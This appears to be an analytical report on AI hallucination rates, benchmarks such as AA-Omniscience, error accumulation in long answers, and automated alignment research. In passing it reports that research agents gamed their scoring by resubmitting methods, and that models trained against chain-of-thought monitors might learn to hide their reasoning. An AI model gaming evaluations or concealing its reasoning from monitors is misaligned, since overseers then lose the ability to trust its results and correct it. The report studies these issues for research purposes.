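The count may also miss a growing share of the problem. If lawyers' tools behave like the models in HalluHard, adding search will remove most invented cases but leave many real cases that don't support the argument. A clerk can quickly find that a case doesn't exist, but it takes legal judgement to show that a real case doesn't support the claim it's cited for. Lawyers also make this mistake without AI, so a tracker of fabricated citations would probably leave out many of these errors.

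### What developers credit for the falls

Developers describe their training in general terms. According to thezvi's summary, Google's report on Argon lists data filtering, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, but gives few details because Google treats them as trade secrets. The report describes these as training methods and does not credit them with reducing hallucinations. Geekweek mentions that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to try different approaches and catch their own mistakes, but links this to following safety rules. Reinforcement learning alone would not fully explain the fall in hallucinations anyway, since standard reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer in *AbstentionBench* and in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

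None of these accounts credits interpretability. They don't credit robustness research either, partly because OpenAI's documents cover hallucination separately and use "robustness" for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and to prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show far fewer wrong answers and almost the same number of right ones. Training the model to decline when it is unsure would produce this pattern and is a plausible cause, but Google may have reached the same result in another way.

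Accuracy has a better-known explanation. When Grok 4 led on accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to the model's size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters, and the computing power used for pre-training. Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's strong position in the same round to low hallucination rates.

Changes in scoring may also have encouraged developers to train for abstention, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its widely followed Intelligence Index in version 4.0, released in January 2026. In the current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Argon's results raises its score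 by answering one more question only when its chance of being right is above about 50%.

The incentive is weak, though, because a model could still lead the index if it usually guessed. GPT-5.5 took first place in April 2026 with a hallucination rate of 86%. Developers may have had stronger reasons to reduce hallucinations, such as customer complaints.

Google uses probes on Argon's activations as a safeguard while the model is running, alongside classifiers and monitors that read its chain of thought. It also says it avoids using its monitors' outputs as a training signal, because a model trained against a monitor might learn to hide its reasoning. Prasad and colleagues' method depends on using probe outputs as a training signal. If Google applies the same rule to probes that detect hallucinations, it could use them to flag or withhold answers but not to reward the model for correcting itself.

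## Will the gains be incremental?

One cautious expectation is that explainability and robustness research will make hallucination gradually rarer, but that people will still have to check what models tell them. A testable version is that by the end of 2028, no outside group will have confirmed that any single method from either programme cuts false claims in a leading model's long answers by 90% at roughly the same coverage, and people will still need to check any answer they act on. The date and the 90% are arbitrary, but without such figures almost any outcome could count as incremental.

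The need for checking depends on severity as well as on the error rate. Checking is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors that checking catches × cost of a missed error > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, checking saves time only when more than 10% of answers are wrong. If it wastes ten hours, that threshold drops to 0.33%. Checking can therefore still be necessary after a large fall in hallucination. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 70% below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, an abrupt drop by most standards, but a lawyer would still have to check its answers.

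The argument that the gains will be incremental has four premises: remedies overlap, small error rates accumulate, laboratory methods reach products slowly, and people move to harder tasks as models improve.

### Remedies that catch the same errors

If three methods each remove 30% of errors and work independently, about 34% of the errors remain (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If all three remove the same errors, 70% remain.

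Overlap can also limit how many errors a combination of methods can remove. For example, a model's errors might be 60% unstable guesses, which change from one sample to the next, and 40% false memories, which it repeats every time. A method that catches half of the guesses and none of the memories removes 30% of all errors. Three such methods, if they catch guesses independently of one another, leave 47.5% of the errors (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³), and adding more of them can't bring that below 40%.

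Repeated errors are harder to catch than others. *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) describes a project funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Dilek Hakkani-Tur, one of the project's leaders, says that no method can currently detect when a model is confidently wrong at every temperature. That is slightly too strong, since Orgad and colleagues' probes identified questions to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer somewhat better than chance.

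Different models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, because it gave weak and strong models equal weight. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

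Combining detectors has also brought limited gains. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three combinations of language models as detectors. The combinations gave steadier results than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure. Combining models may help even less as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both err, they agree on the wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer.

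One likely reason is that writing and checking draw on the same memory. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those writing more accurate Chinese descriptions of people and things also tended to be better at marking hallucinated passages. A model that has learned that the bridge opened in 1932 will tend to write 1932 and then approve that date when checking.

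These studies combine language models that rely largely on what they have learned. Remedies that use different evidence may overlap less. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, separate errors into four kinds, which suit different detectors:

| Kind of error | Detector that suits it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Comparison with outside evidence |
| The model has learned a false fact | Comparison with outside evidence |
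| A word in the question distracts the model | Removing the word and asking again |
| The answer varies from sample to sample | Measures of uncertainty |

In an example of distraction, a model was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. It chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, possibly because it linked the record label more strongly with him. Tong and colleagues' detector finds the keyword that most affects the choice, removes it and has the model answer again. The model often switches to the right answer if its first was wrong, but tends to become unsure if its first was right. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary knowledge. However, it works by comparing two candidate answers, and open questions don't supply them.

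*HACK* (2025) found that steering reduced hallucinations when the model knew the right answer but not when it lacked the knowledge. A search tool could supply the missing knowledge, so the gains from steering and search should overlap less than the gains from two steering methods.

Experiments that combine remedies partly support this. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) reports that its method suppressed more hallucinations when combined with either of two existing editing methods. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) combined its method with DoLa and with VCD, another decoding method. Adding its method reduced hallucinations and improved the model's reasoning, whereas VCD alone had lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 0.7 points. But a combination can outperform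 each of its methods even when they prevent many of the same errors. To measure this overlap, researchers have to compare the number of errors that remain under the combination with the number expected if the methods were independent.

In Prasad and colleagues' results, inserted passages alone cut false claims by 31% and training alone by 10%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would give a 38% cut. The actual cut was 57%, because training also improved the passages. Overlap is therefore a good reason to expect little from a second method of the same type, but not from every combination.

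### Small error rates in long answers

If each of the n claims in a report independently has probability p of being false, the share of reports with at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False claims | 10 claims per report | 50 claims per report | 200 claims per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% still leaves 40% of 50-claim reports with an error. For 95% of those reports to be error-free, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentyfold improvement on 2%. Current results for long answers are far from that. After Prasad and colleagues' training, the average answer still contained about seven unresolved false claims.

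The table overstates how many reports contain errors because it treats errors as independent. A model often bases further claims on its first mistake, so errors cluster. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 reports of 50 claims each contain 1,000 false claims. If these are independent, about 640 reports have at least one. If they come in groups of five, each within one report, at most 200 reports are affected. Those reports would contain more errors, but readers would probably notice more easily that something was wrong.

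A system can also check its own draft. If it caught and fixed 90% of its false claims, its error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and only about 10% of 50-claim reports would contain an error. To do this, it would need a source of evidence other than the memory that produced the errors, such as a search tool. Some false claims also don't ruin a report because they don't affect its conclusions.

The way errors accumulate in long answers determines how far error rates have to fall before people can stop checking those answers. Accumulation supports the prediction that checking will remain necessary, but it doesn't show how fast error rates will fall or whether progress will come in small steps or large ones.

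### From the laboratory to products

Many methods for reducing hallucination need access that customers of commercial models don't have. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works related to reducing hallucination without retraining and compares ten representative methods. Five need only the model's text interface, two need its token scores, one needs to read its intermediate layers, and two need to change its activations. A customer with only a text interface can use the first five, but normally only the developer or someone running an open model can use the last three.

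Upkeep is another obstacle. Six of the 16 core studies of internal states in Huang's review use calibration examples to choose a direction or a setting. A developer may have to repeat that work for each new model, and perhaps for each new prompt format, because steering repaired far fewer invented actions after Aghzal and colleagues changed how the prompt listed the options. The benefit can also be small and uneven. In one comparison that Huang reports, labelling each passage with its source raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one dataset, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall.

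Computing cost is becoming less of a barrier. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five specialised judges that cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol. They matched or approached a general language model at detecting factual errors and conflicts with a supplied text, but were worse at detecting faulty logic and failures to follow instructions. A product could use the cheap judges to check facts and reserve the expensive model for checking logic.

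Apart from Google's probes on Argon, there is little direct evidence of adoption. Most of the work is very recent. Huang classifies 48 of the 116 works as about internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, although this partly reflects the review's emphasis on steering. The CEDAR project began in 2026 and promises prototype software, which is still some way from a product.

Retrieval gives a rough idea of how long adoption can take. Researchers introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. By the end of 2023, Crovitz described in *AI gets accurate* a Microsoft chatbot that often cited highly rated news sources and identified known falsehoods. Crovitz is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses those ratings to Microsoft, so he had an interest in presenting the product favourably. If adoption again took three years, a method published today would not reach products until after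 2028.

Changes to training can spread much faster, because they add no computation when the model answers and don't require giving customers access to the model's internals. Changes to scoring can also be quick. AA-Omniscience joined Artificial Analysis' main index four months after Kalai and colleagues argued for penalising wrong answers, though their paper may not have prompted the change. Slow adoption is therefore a plausible assumption for probes and steering, but a weak one for training models to decline to answer.

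### Longer and harder tasks

As models become more reliable, people give them more to do. If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1% while its typical report grows from 50 claims to 200, the average number of false claims per report doubles from one to two.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reviews the scientific evidence and describes a similar pattern. It says hallucinations have generally become less likely, but systems still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks, and agents fail more often on longer ones. The findings on mistakes and agent failures cover errors of all kinds, so they don't show how much of the problem is hallucination. The report's example of a task agents can't do, planning and booking a trip, is also based on older systems.

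Hallucinations can do more harm in agents, even if they are no more frequent, because an agent may act on one before anyone reads it. Agents working together can also pass errors to one another, as when a lead agent divides a literature review among others and builds on whatever they return. If all of them run on the same model, they may make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

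This premise is a prediction about what users will experience, and it could hold even if the research succeeds completely on today's tasks. With web search, GPT-5 Thinking already answered about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If an error on such a question would waste only 20 minutes, then by the earlier rule it isn't worth spending a minute to check the answer. A fair test of the incremental claim should hold the tasks fixed, because otherwise people could always keep the claim true by attempting harder ones.

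### Abrupt falls after changes in training

The case for expecting more than incremental gains starts with the large reductions already achieved. The hallucination rate of Google's leading model fell by 38 points between two versions, with almost no loss of right answers. With a small change to the training problems, Shi and colleagues got a model that had almost never declined unanswerable word problems to decline most of them.

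Such jumps are plausible because models often already contain information about whether they can answer a question correctly. Training that rewards using this information can change behaviour quickly, because the model doesn't have to learn many new facts. If the same is true of long answers, one well-designed reward could produce another large fall in hallucination.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a reward for this purpose on two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model checks each response against retrieved documents. The reward is all or nothing, so a single contradiction reduces it to zero, which directly addresses the accumulation problem. On the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the more factual responses reduced hallucination in long answers by only 1 point, and training on preferences between responses reduced it by 8.5 points. Reinforcement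 learning with the new reward reduced it more than either. But a model can also avoid contradictions by making fewer or vaguer claims, so the number of correct claims matters too.

Prasad and colleagues supervised this kind of training with probes, which take little compute. Such training could therefore become routine, but their result comes from one company and one mid-sized model.

Whether these falls refute the claim that gains will be incremental depends partly on what counts as robustness research. This report's definition includes training a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, even if developers call it something else. By that definition, and with a threshold below 90%, robustness research has already produced abrupt gains on short questions. If Google achieved its reductions by other means, they don't count as gains from robustness research.

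However, a model can gain from declining to answer only once on a given type of question. A model that already declines whenever it is unsure makes only confident errors, and current detectors miss most of these. Argon is close to that point on AA-Omniscience, where it gives about two wrong answers per 100 questions. No leading model has shown a comparable fall in wrong answers on long answers with references, so one may still be possible there.

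### Automated alignment research

AI systems could also speed up the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. One is hallucination, which they define as making claims that a supplied source doesn't support. Another is concealing uncertainty, or answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance. Inventing a fact, such as the title of a paper, when there is no source isn't a separate category, though concealing uncertainty comes close.

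For each behaviour, the system worked as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others each proposed a method, wrote the code and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests.
4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model or training on test data. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for follow-up also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

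Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The best automated method did better than the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. Even so, the agents are much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

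The evidence on hallucination itself is narrower. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is far smaller than a commercial flagship. The unseen test, SummEdits, measures whether a model can judge if a summary is consistent with its source, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model writes fewer unsupported claims. The best method also lowered the model's score for following instructions by roughly 10 points. The method still passed the check for side effects because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

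In a trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. The audit gives a single score for all ten behaviours, so it is weak evidence about hallucination alone.

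Scores rose step by step within each run, so in that sense the gains were incremental. But if automated teams can take 150 small steps in two days, someone comparing models a year apart may see a single large drop in hallucination. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that gains will be incremental, because the other premises rely on how human researchers have worked so far.

Two problems could slow such progress. Some failures appear only in work that lasts for days, and agents can't try hundreds of remedies if each trial takes that long. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. The agents also need a reliable score. If the grading model marks 1932 as the correct year for the bridge's opening, the agents will select methods that make other models answer 1932, even if that year is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you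 think* (2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

Deliberate cheating was a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where agents resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. They caution that agents trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

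### Dated forecasts

Early forecasts that hallucination would soon disappear have done badly. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucination would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him $25,000 and later reported that Suleyman's definition allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

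In the ordinary sense of the words, Suleyman's forecast failed. Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience in November 2025 but answered 39% of the questions incorrectly. The results are mixed even under the looser definition, which sets the limit at 20%. GPT-5 Thinking with web search was well below that on SimpleQA, but the best configuration in HalluHard still hallucinated in about 30% of cases. The 20% figure comes from Suleyman's opponent, so it may not be exactly what Suleyman meant.

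In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* reported a similar prediction from a former Google researcher. A year later, OpenAI released o4-mini, which was wrong on 75% of SimpleQA questions. Someone could argue that the problem was "solvable" by then because the means to solve it existed, but it had not been solved.

Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models would "begin to stop" making things up, which is too vague to score. Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, were more sceptical and at one point put the chance at 8%. The market's description quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". Models still made errors in 2026, so the sceptics were right about the deadline, but this doesn't prove Bender's much stronger claim.

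None of these outcomes shows that progress will be incremental. A forecast of near-elimination can fail even if hallucination falls by half in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more useful assessment of the present, concluding that no combination of methods yet provides the high reliability that critical uses require, and that new training methods and tools usually reduce failures without eliminating them. These conclusions support continued checking, but they set no limit on how large the next reduction could be.

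Predictions about the two research programmes are much vaguer than those about hallucination. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them could widen as models grow, but they give no date or measure. Chen and colleagues say automated research on well-understood failures may become practical "in the near term".

A more exact forecast about explainability would be hard to score because, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, the standardised data needed to track explainability over time do not exist. A forecaster could instead predict a narrower measure, such as the number of false claims that a leading model makes per long answer with and without a probe.
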